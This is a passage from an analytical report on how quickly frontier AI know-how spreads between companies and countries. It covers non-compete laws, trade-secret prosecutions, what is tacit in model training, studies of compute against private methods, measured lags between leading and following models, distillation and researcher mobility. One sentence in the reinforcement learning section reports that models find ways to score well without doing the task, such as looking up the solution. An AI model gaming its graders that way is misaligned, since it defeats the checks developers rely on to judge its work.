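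Washington's ban matters more to technology firms than most state bans, because Microsoft and Amazon are based there. In 2020 the state had banned non-competes only for people who earned less than about $100,000. Peak, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, says that fears about that law proved unfounded and that Microsoft soon dropped non-competes for most of its staff. Cooley's *What Employers Should Know About Washington's New Ban on Noncompete Agreements* (2026) notes that the new law also covers certain agreements to repay a signing or retention bonus, which can serve as substitutes for non-competes.

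Florida's law of 2025 is the most favourable to employers. It requires courts to block the new job unless the employee produces strong evidence against doing so, and it allows up to four years of garden leave on full basic salary. Four years is longer than most of the delays managers in the Yale survey expected for a major innovation, so a leading firm in Florida could in principle keep people away from rivals until what they knew was common knowledge. Few economists have had time to study whether firms use the law this way.

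In Britain, judges decide case by case whether a non-compete goes further than the employer needs. In 2023 the government proposed a three-month limit but never enacted it. In November 2025 a new government asked for views on several options, including a complete ban. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was using non-competes in London of six months for some staff and up to a year for senior researchers, and that some of them received full pay while not working. Google could not impose the same terms on its researchers in California. A year away sets an AI researcher back more than it would an engine designer, because AI methods change faster, and it benefits the employer more for the same reason.

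Chinese law allows non-competes only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer must pay them while the restriction lasts, and if the contract doesn't set an amount, courts by default award 30% of their former salary. An AI researcher who leaves a laboratory in Beijing may therefore have to wait longer to join a competitor than one who leaves a laboratory in San Francisco.

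### AI companies in court

Most leading American AI companies are in California, where they cannot use non-competes and have to rely on trade secret law. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk describe a common pattern in the resulting lawsuits, in which an employee allegedly copies files during the last days in a job, hides it, and goes straight to a competitor. They warn that such files could save a rival "years and billions of dollars", but they are lawyers who advise companies on this problem, and they give no evidence for the figure.

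In an early case, Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, left in 2016 to start a company, which Uber bought within months for a reported $680 million. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that Levandowski had taken thousands of files. The judge ordered Levandowski to stop working on the disputed technology, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it. In this case the law did interrupt the transfer, but only after Levandowski had been at Uber for most of a year.

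The courts acted faster against Xuechen Li, an engineer who left Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025 for a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models. Within days of the lawsuit, a California judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. So even in California, an employer can sometimes keep a person away from a rival for a while if it has evidence that the person took something.

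xAI had less success against OpenAI itself. In September 2025 it accused OpenAI of hiring its staff in order to get its source code and its methods of building data centres quickly. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint, while allowing xAI to file a new version. xAI had described what its former employees did, but not facts showing that OpenAI had told them to take secrets or had used any. That is a hard thing to show from outside, and if what the new recruits brought was mostly in their heads, there may be no files to find.

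The most serious criminal case is against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Starting in May 2022, Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while discussing a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founding another. The files covered the chips, networking and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone in China had built anything with the files. Google discovered the copying only in late 2023, more than a year after it began, so the conviction came too late to delay anyone who could use the files.

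## What is tacit in training a frontier AI model, and how much is it worth?

AI developers have published much of what a competent outsider needs to build a modern language model. Much of what they keep private seems to be secret rather than tacit, because it is in code and data that another team could use. The more tacit skills are probably keeping a very large training run going and judging which experiments are worth running. The main statistical study suggests that private know-how matters less at the frontier than training compute does, but it can't fully separate the two effects.

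### Architecture and training methods

A model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns its input into an output, is the most codified part of the know-how. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has about nine pages on architecture, including the equations.

A published method may still fail when it is scaled up. One recent method, hyper-connections, widens the channel that carries information from each layer of a model to the next. DeepSeek found that training often became numerically unstable when it stacked many such layers. It solved this by constraining the matrix that mixes the channel's contents so that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to one, which stops the signal from growing from layer to layer. The original method was a little like the circuit diagram for the TEA laser, which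 was correct but did not show how long a wire should be. But DeepSeek published its solution, so other teams don't have to rediscover it.

### Data selection

DeepSeek trained the larger of its two models on 33 trillion tokens (fragments of text), but its report spends less than a page on how it built that dataset. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of what AI developers disclose, found that training data and training compute were among the subjects they were least open about.

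Developers decide which documents to keep, which duplicates to remove and how much of each kind of text to use. They carry out these decisions with programs, so the results are largely codified inside the company. This resembles Wyeth's process for making Premarin, which an expert could explain to a competent team in a few months. The people who chose the filters may have relied on tacit judgement, but a rival that has the filters needs that judgement only to improve them.

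*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that good data selection reduces the compute needed by up to a factor of three, but describes them as highly uncertain.

### Reinforcement learning environments

To train a model with reinforcement learning, developers need an environment for it to work in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, along with tasks and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use these environments, and report that developers make some themselves and buy others from specialist firms, typically paying $200 to $2,000 per task. An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other developers. A follower with enough money can therefore buy some of this know-how, much as a chipmaker buys machines.

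The interviewees thought the hard part was maintaining quality. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, such as looking up the solution, and closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Tasks also have to be difficult but not impossible, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. That rule is easy to write down, but how to invent a realistic task that teaches something useful is harder to explain. Some interviewees sell environments, so they had a reason to stress how hard good ones are to make.

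### Keeping a large run going

A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Chips fail during the run, and sometimes the model's error suddenly jumps. Engineers then have to work out whether the hardware, the data or the training method is at fault, and decide whether to wait or to return to a saved copy of the model and change something.

Some remedies for instability are standard, such as limiting the size of each adjustment to the weights. DeepSeek's report has a section on reducing instability. DeepSeek also wrote software that makes the same calculation give exactly the same result every time, which should make faults easier to trace. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) still described large-scale reinforcement learning as "notoriously prone to instability", although Meta said its new system avoided the problem.

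Training a frontier model has a lot in common with raising the yield of a chip factory. Some faults appear only at full scale, where each attempt is expensive, so engineers get little practice fixing them. People can't tell from the finished model which faults its makers fixed. Much of the skill is therefore probably tacit, but there is little public evidence of how much time an experienced team saves.

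### Choosing experiments

AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which could learn from the leaders' successes, used much more compute for experiments than for final runs. A researcher who can guess which experiments will succeed therefore saves a company a lot of money.

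Small experiments can be misleading. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used fairly small models to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more data, and their answer put too much into model size. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase the two equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction would have cut the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7 for a developer who had followed the earlier advice.

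Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. Most of the other changes they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Someone who tested the transformer only on tiny models would have underestimated it. Their models were also tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for larger models are extrapolations.

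### Why a valuable idea can fit in a conversation

DeepMind's correction took expensive experiments to find but can be passed on in one sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found this to be common. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. An insight may fit into a few sentences or take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement.

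An insight's value doesn't seem to depend much on its size. The central idea of the transformer is among the most valuable in the field, and experts at RAND's workshop said someone could give away such an idea in casual conversation. Sometimes outsiders can learn something valuable just by seeing the product. Once a company releases a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, its rivals know that the approach works.

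The report draws on the opinions of 20 experts, and its detailed examples come from published research. Short insights may be more likely than long ones to become public and famous, so these examples probably make insights look shorter than they usually are.

The recipient also needs absorptive capacity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is useful only to a recipient with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. For such a recipient, an insight can be worth more than a copy of a finished model, because it can improve every model the recipient trains until a better one replaces it, which may take anywhere from weeks to years.

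### Measuring the "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what private know-how is worth. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

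Here y is the model's score after an allowance for guessing, and C is its training compute (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens). The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and rises more steeply as the score approaches 100%. The period term captures progress that all developers shared. The developer term is a company's average advantage over small developers that used the same compute in the same period, and the model term is whatever remains.

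The estimate of b was 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by b converts it into powers of ten of compute. For example, Microsoft's developer term was 1.41, and 1.41 / 0.79 is 1.78, so its models performed as if they had used about 60 times (10^1.78) their actual compute. The largest advantage, mostly relevant to smaller models, was about 61-fold, while DeepSeek's was only 2.3-fold.

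Even with the effects of developer and period removed, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. Developers may not fully understand why some of their models turn out better than others, which would be a case of causal ambiguity. But some of the models were built for special purposes and were not meant to do well on a general test.

Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but it mattered far more at the frontier. The table shows how much each term contributed to two changes in log-odds. The first is the rise from the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the change between two models that only just passed a score of 15%, the later of which used about 50 times less compute.

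| Term | Best model: 30.2% to 84.6% | Smallest model above 15%: 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The compute used to train the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold, more than enough to account for all of the improvement in its performance. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that private know-how is more useful for making small, cheap models.

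### What the study cannot see

OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate, as they did for 15 other models. They got similar results without the models with estimated compute, but leaving those out also removed several of the most important models. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because most of the 809 models are versions of 211 base models.

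The results depend on the test. On a mathematics benchmark, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but the gap between efficient and inefficient models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. The developer term can also include gains from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The equation doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model, so some of the "secret sauce" may be another developer's compute.

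The study also left out ten reasoning models, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. When they were included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become standard, so the study provides little evidence about the know-how behind the reinforcement learning that produces them.

A deeper problem is that the developers with the best models also used the most compute. All of OpenAI's models were in the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute, so it is hard to tell whether they did well because they used more compute or because OpenAI made them. In the full sample, the difference between OpenAI's developer term and Meta's is equivalent to using about twice as much compute. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to only that high-compute half, the published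 coefficients imply a difference equivalent to about 30 times as much. Neither figure is reliable, but together they show how uncertain the value of private know-how is at the frontier.

Using a lot of compute also takes know-how. A company that cannot keep a large run stable will not benefit from its extra chips, but in the equation the whole benefit counts as an effect of compute. So does some of the advantage of methods, like the transformer, that help more at larger scale. The 80 to 90% figure is therefore better read as the share due to compute among teams that already know how to use it.

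### Are secrets worth more than a tenfold larger cluster?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected private know-how to matter much more. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, he predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster" of chips.

His argument starts from an estimate, in the essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, that better algorithms made training a little over three times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates close to this, ranging from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. At his estimated rate, if a leader kept all its improvements secret and its rivals found none of their own, its advantage would be equivalent to having ten times as much compute after two years and a hundred times as much after four. Aschenbrenner thought large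 gaps were likely because the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. They were also working on new methods, including reinforcement learning, that would let progress continue when they ran short of text to train on.

But rivals do find improvements, or learn about them. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress alone made models 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, which is also roughly threefold a year. This suggests that, up to early 2025, much of the progress Aschenbrenner described reached developers in general. No large gap has appeared since. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have been only about four months behind the best closed ones on average. Aschenbrenner could still be right, since he expected American companies to be years ahead only if they kept their secrets, and the gap may be small because those secrets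 leaked.

Meta's experience is better evidence for his view. Meta had plenty of compute but had fallen behind, and in June 2025 it set up a new laboratory to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (The Next Web, 2026). Over nine months the laboratory rebuilt Meta's architecture, training methods and data selection. Meta found that it could then match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. That comparison comes from Meta's own tests on small models, but it suggests that better know-how can be worth a tenfold increase in compute to a company whose methods were poor. It also suggests that a rich company with experienced staff can improve that much in less than a year.

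Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. If a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and its methods are ten times as efficient, it has a hundred times as much effective compute. The follower could cut that gap to tenfold either by learning all the leader's methods or by getting as many chips as the leader. Aschenbrenner's comparison holds only if the leader's private methods are worth more than a factor of ten, and there is no good evidence that they are worth that much between today's leading developers. The follower would also have good reason to prefer the chips, because it could use them to run the experiments that might uncover the methods.

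## How long have leads in AI lasted so far?

Rivals have usually matched a leading AI model within four to eight months of its release. That is faster than the one to three years that managers in the Yale survey expected for a major innovation in ordinary industry. But most of these lags come from comparing test scores, and a follower can reach the same score without learning how the leader did it.

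### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

| Leader's model | Follower's model | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020 | 7 | Better than GPT-3 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022 | 23 | Deliberate copy, about as good |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), late 2020 | Academic team's version, mid-2021 | 7 | Nearly as good |
| o1 (OpenAI), September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | Close on some tests |
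| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | Similar on US government tests |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), December 2025 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), June 2026 | 6 | Similar on US government tests |

GPT-3 was a language model much larger than its predecessors. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how nine models of this kind spread between organisations. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3 but didn't publish it for another year. Other organisations had similar models from May 2021. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to deliberately replicate GPT-3, came 23 months after the original.

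Little of that time went into the copying. Cottier estimated that Meta's project lasted 78 days and had a core team of 11 people, compared with 92 days and 25 people for GPT-3. The compute cost about $6 million, including trial and error, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. Meta took about 85% as long as OpenAI and spent an eighth as much on compute, whereas Mansfield's imitators on average took 70% as long and spent 65% as much. The cost estimate for GPT-3 could be wrong by a factor of about three, and some of the saving probably came from better chips.

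The table leaves out failed attempts, as Mansfield's sample did. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 but ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. A Chinese model, PanGu-α, also seems to have been a failed attempt to match GPT-3.

According to Epoch AI, a small academic team took less than seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, even though little information about it was public. Reasoning models spread even faster, with several companies releasing their own within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have needed only about a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess.

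As with the TEA laser, the lag depends on when you start counting. Buck and Anders recall in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI had an early version of o1's method by November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months. DeepSeek's lag was 14 months counted from then, but four months counted from o1's release. OpenAI also finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. A lag counted from release measures how fast rivals respond once they know something works, and leaves out the time when only the leader knew.

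### How far behind are open-weight models?

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

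A gap in points can be converted into months by finding when a closed model had the same score. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. This puts Kimi K2.6 between five and eight months behind the closed models, though the uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between the three.

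Epoch AI had measured a gap of 7 points and three months in October 2025, so *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly. A one-month increase is weak evidence of a trend, because the scores change when Epoch updates the index. In October, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was about 7 points behind GPT-5, but by May the difference was less than 3 points.

Followers look further behind on tests they have not seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own published results, the model was about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) found a gap of about eight months on its own set of tests, some of them unpublished. The model scored 96–97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs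 in a different programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

To combine the tests, CAISI assumes that the probability of a model solving a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 more points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. A gap of eight months can therefore make a large practical difference.

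CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it didn't pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. Outsiders can't check the unpublished tests, but other researchers have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and put open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for a public test or accidentally include its questions in the training data.

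Estimates of the gap can differ even for a single model. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On cybersecurity tasks alone, CAISI judged it similar to a model that was four months old.

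More recent figures are towards the middle of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models were 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity, and a September one that they were about seven months behind at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Many of the best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so the gap between American and Chinese models is largely the same as the gap between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. Chinese models were behind by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

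Stanford University's annual AI Index makes China's lag look smaller. It put the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This is compatible with a gap of several months, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much estimates of the lead can differ for a single model. Moonshot said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind the best closed models, and that Moonshot lagged less in post-training than in pre-training. He thought the gap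 had shrunk in months, but that each month now brought more progress.

British and American government evaluators then tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

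The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor result. This is plausible because a follower can copy only what the leader's model will produce, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. But a shortage of compute or suitable training tasks could also explain it.

The gap could soon grow. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

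### Why a benchmark gap is not a know-how gap

A lower score may reflect a shortage of chips rather than skill. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored only about 2 points lower. Moonshot probably isn't six months behind OpenAI in everything it knows, since it came this close with so much less compute.

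More compute does not guarantee a better model either. Elon Musk's xAI may have used about 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. The figure for Grok 4 is also speculative, but the difference in compute is too large to dismiss entirely.

Distillation distorts the comparison in the other direction. A follower that trains on a stronger model's answers can raise its scores without being able to produce those answers from scratch. Buck and Anders think that open-weight developers have probably relied heavily on distillation, and that the gap in scores therefore understates how far their methods lag. Like a chipmaker that depends on ASML's machines, a developer that depends on a stronger model can lose much of its progress if the supplier cuts it off.

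The two distortions may roughly cancel out, but nobody knows whether they do. Distillation complicated the "secret sauce" study in a similar way.

### Three ways to catch up with less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI considered three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might catch up. Each helps only if it raises the follower's efficiency by a larger factor than the leader's. If both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

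A follower can try to invent better methods faster than the leader. A shortage of compute gives it a reason to take risks on methods that use less, and DeepSeek has come up with several good ones. But testing new methods also takes compute, and some of the most important advances, such as the transformer, save more at larger scales. The leading American companies also pay far more, so they can probably attract the best researchers. Ho thought the leaders were, if anything, more likely to find the next big improvement.

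A follower can instead replicate the leader's methods. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others have more reason to pursue it, as they did with reasoning models. But if a follower understood a new method on the day of the leader's release and then took three months to train its own model, the leader would have those three months to improve. In practice, followers also have to work out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI have still had to pay for their own experiments despite copying. Leaders can also read what their followers publish, and they hire people from less wealthy laboratories.

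The third way is distillation, which Ho considered the most promising. DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train several smaller models. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American schools, R1 scored 79.8% and a somewhat smaller model trained on its answers scored 72.6%. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%. The training took about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its model Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from it.

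The compute saved by distillation is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on the test. Distilling R1 raised scores on a set of science questions as much as a several-fold increase in pre-training compute would have, but on a set of mathematics problems it matched a more than hundredfold increase. Another open model, Olmo 3, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its training. Ho guessed that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold on a broad range of tasks.

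Distillation also has limits. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, and a leader can reserve its best models for selected customers. The strongest reasoning models seem to need large-scale reinforcement learning, and a follower still has to build the environments and run that training itself.

Ho concluded that these methods narrow a tenfold compute gap but probably do not close it. The evidence is thin, as he admitted, and a big algorithmic breakthrough could change the answer. Still, the argument fits the record so far. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be a year behind. If distillation made the follower three times as efficient, the gap would shrink to about 3.3-fold, or roughly six months of the leader's growth. A follower could therefore lag by six months even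 with no disadvantage in know-how.

If compute explains most of the lag, the supply of chips matters more than how fast secrets leak. Ho wrote that the leading American companies would soon have data centres each costing tens of billions of dollars and containing millions of chips. Export controls hamper Chinese companies, and China lags in making its own AI chips, although its companies can rent or smuggle foreign ones. The compute gap could therefore widen in the near term.

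Ho thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was less certain about later years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said the gap may be widening.

### Who moves where

Researchers often move between the leading American companies. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng rejoined OpenAI, becoming the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year. Meta spent heavily to recruit leading researchers, but several soon left. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes these moves and reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, which Apple is suing.

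Moves like these give companies many chances to learn about one another's methods. They can also disrupt research that depends on a team working together for years. Because people move in both directions, these moves help keep the leading companies level with one another more than they help outsiders.

Statistical evidence also shows this churn, but it is older and covers many firms outside the frontier, including banks and supermarkets. Li and colleagues used employment records to track people in AI-related jobs between 2010 and 2022. The tenth of firms that hired the most of these people made 56% of the hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet firms often lost a strong position in hiring. In the United States, only 73% of the firms most central to these moves were still among the most central a year later, compared with 91% for other kinds of work. These percentages measure how long firms stay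 central, not how long employees stay with a firm.

The study counts only moves between firms with headquarters in the same region, so it cannot show how many people go to China. Epoch AI says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay is probably one reason, since a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. But even a few returning researchers could matter, because one of them may be able to explain a valuable algorithmic insight in a short conversation.

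Some know-how spreads without anyone changing jobs. When asked in an interview how the leading companies' secrets get out, the podcaster Shawn Wang answered "just San Francisco parties" (Schneider and Hauser 2024, *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*). Such gossip mostly benefits people in San Francisco, and Almeida and Kogut found a similar local pattern among chip engineers in Silicon Valley. Wang also pointed out that people constantly leave the leading companies and take their knowledge with them.

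Wang's co-host, Alessio Fanelli, thought that having worked on a leading model helped a lot, but that the benefit varied. Mistral's founders had worked on Meta's Llama, and soon made a better model for its size. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, yet at the time of the interview Fanelli judged that they had not matched GPT-4. By July 2026 Anthropic had the most advanced widely available model. Its founders' experience at OpenAI may well have helped them build up their own abilities, though it did not let them match OpenAI's immediately.

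Both podcasters doubted that a thief could keep up by stealing a model's weights and the company's emails. Wang said much of the expertise lay in running huge clusters of chips, and some of it might be specific to one company's equipment. Fanelli compared the problem to Soviet chipmaking, where copying a product did not mean mastering the process. They also said the gap between closed and open models was widening, which looks mistaken in hindsight. No open model came close to GPT-4 then, but open models have since stayed within months of the frontier.

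### What is inside information worth?

The most direct estimate of how far insiders are ahead of outsiders comes from a May 2026 blog post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Buck and Anders imagine a choice between working at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and owning a crystal ball that shows everything one would otherwise learn over the next few months. Buck guessed that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed about 2.5 months ahead.

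This is a personal judgement about information that helps make AI safer, not a measurement of how fast training methods leak. The company employees Buck asked gave similar answers, but he said someone should do a proper survey. He also hears a lot of gossip from friends at these companies, and occasionally what seem to be leaks of important secrets. An outsider without such friends would presumably gain more than he would from going inside one of these companies.

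The estimate gives little weight to the secrets a rival would want most. Buck thought the most useful private information concerned how companies train models to behave safely, and that algorithms and architecture had mattered least for that purpose. A rival trying to train a frontier model would probably rank these areas differently, and might value a year's experience of keeping large training runs stable more than any document.

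The post reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the correction to the balance between model size and data before DeepMind published it, so several companies shared what seemed to be one company's discovery. Buck had also heard that OpenAI kept its method for reasoning models secret but wrongly assumed that its rivals already knew it. Leading companies may therefore misjudge how much of a lead their secrets give them.

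Buck expected insiders' advantage to shrink in the short term, because competition forces companies to release models sooner. But if one company used AI to speed up its research and pulled well ahead, it would have less reason to release its best models, and its employees might talk less. Outsiders would then learn about its progress later, and each month of delay would hide more progress than it does now.

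## Why do some technologies leak in a year and others in decades?

Copying tends to take decades when engineers need years to find out why an attempt failed, or when the follower has to learn to make the tools as well as the product. It tends to be fast when the follower can buy the equipment it needs and test each attempt quickly. How hard the leader tries to keep its secrets seems to matter less.

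The table compares the four technologies with frontier AI training. Three of the four have two rows each because they include products that spread at very different speeds. The lags for early engines and the Spey are measured from when the follower received the engine. Those for nuclear weapons and medicines are measured from the start of the follower's own programme, because many states started late and patents can delay a copy for years. The last five columns are rough judgements.

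| Technology | First-copy lag | Competitive-production lag | Feedback on a failed attempt | Checking a copy | Special tools or materials | Who holds the know-how | Leader's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 2 years (Britain) | At least 4–5 years (SMIC) | Weeks to months | Easy | Many, mostly for sale | Teams at several firms | Licences at first, little later |
| Lithography machines | 22 years (immersion DUV), 24 (EUV, light only) | Not yet reached | Months | Fairly easy | Parts that few firms can make | Thousands of people at many firms | None |
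| Early jet engines | 6 months to 2 years | About 2 years | Days to weeks | Fairly easy | Heat-resistant alloys | One firm's engineers | Sample engines, sometimes drawings |
| Modern jet engines | 28 years to certification (Spey) | Over 30 years (Spey), about 20 (fighter), at least 14 (airliner) | Up to several years | Thrust easy, reliability slow | Single-crystal blades, advanced machine tools | Thousands of people at a few firms | Licence for the Spey, none for the newest |
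| Nuclear weapons | 4–11 years for most | No good measure | Quick after a test, but material takes years | Easy with a test | Nuclear material | Thousands of people | From none to extensive |
| Small-molecule drugs | 3–5 years | About the same | Days to weeks | Easy | Few | A small team | None needed |
| Biologics | 6–9 years | About the same | Weeks to months | Hard | Living cells, a suitable plant | A plant's staff | Usually none |
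| Frontier AI models | Usually 4–8 months | 3–10 months on tests | Days in small experiments, months in the largest runs | Easy, except for reliability | Advanced chips, for sale or rent | Mobile staff at several firms | Publications, but little direct teaching |

### Old and new engines

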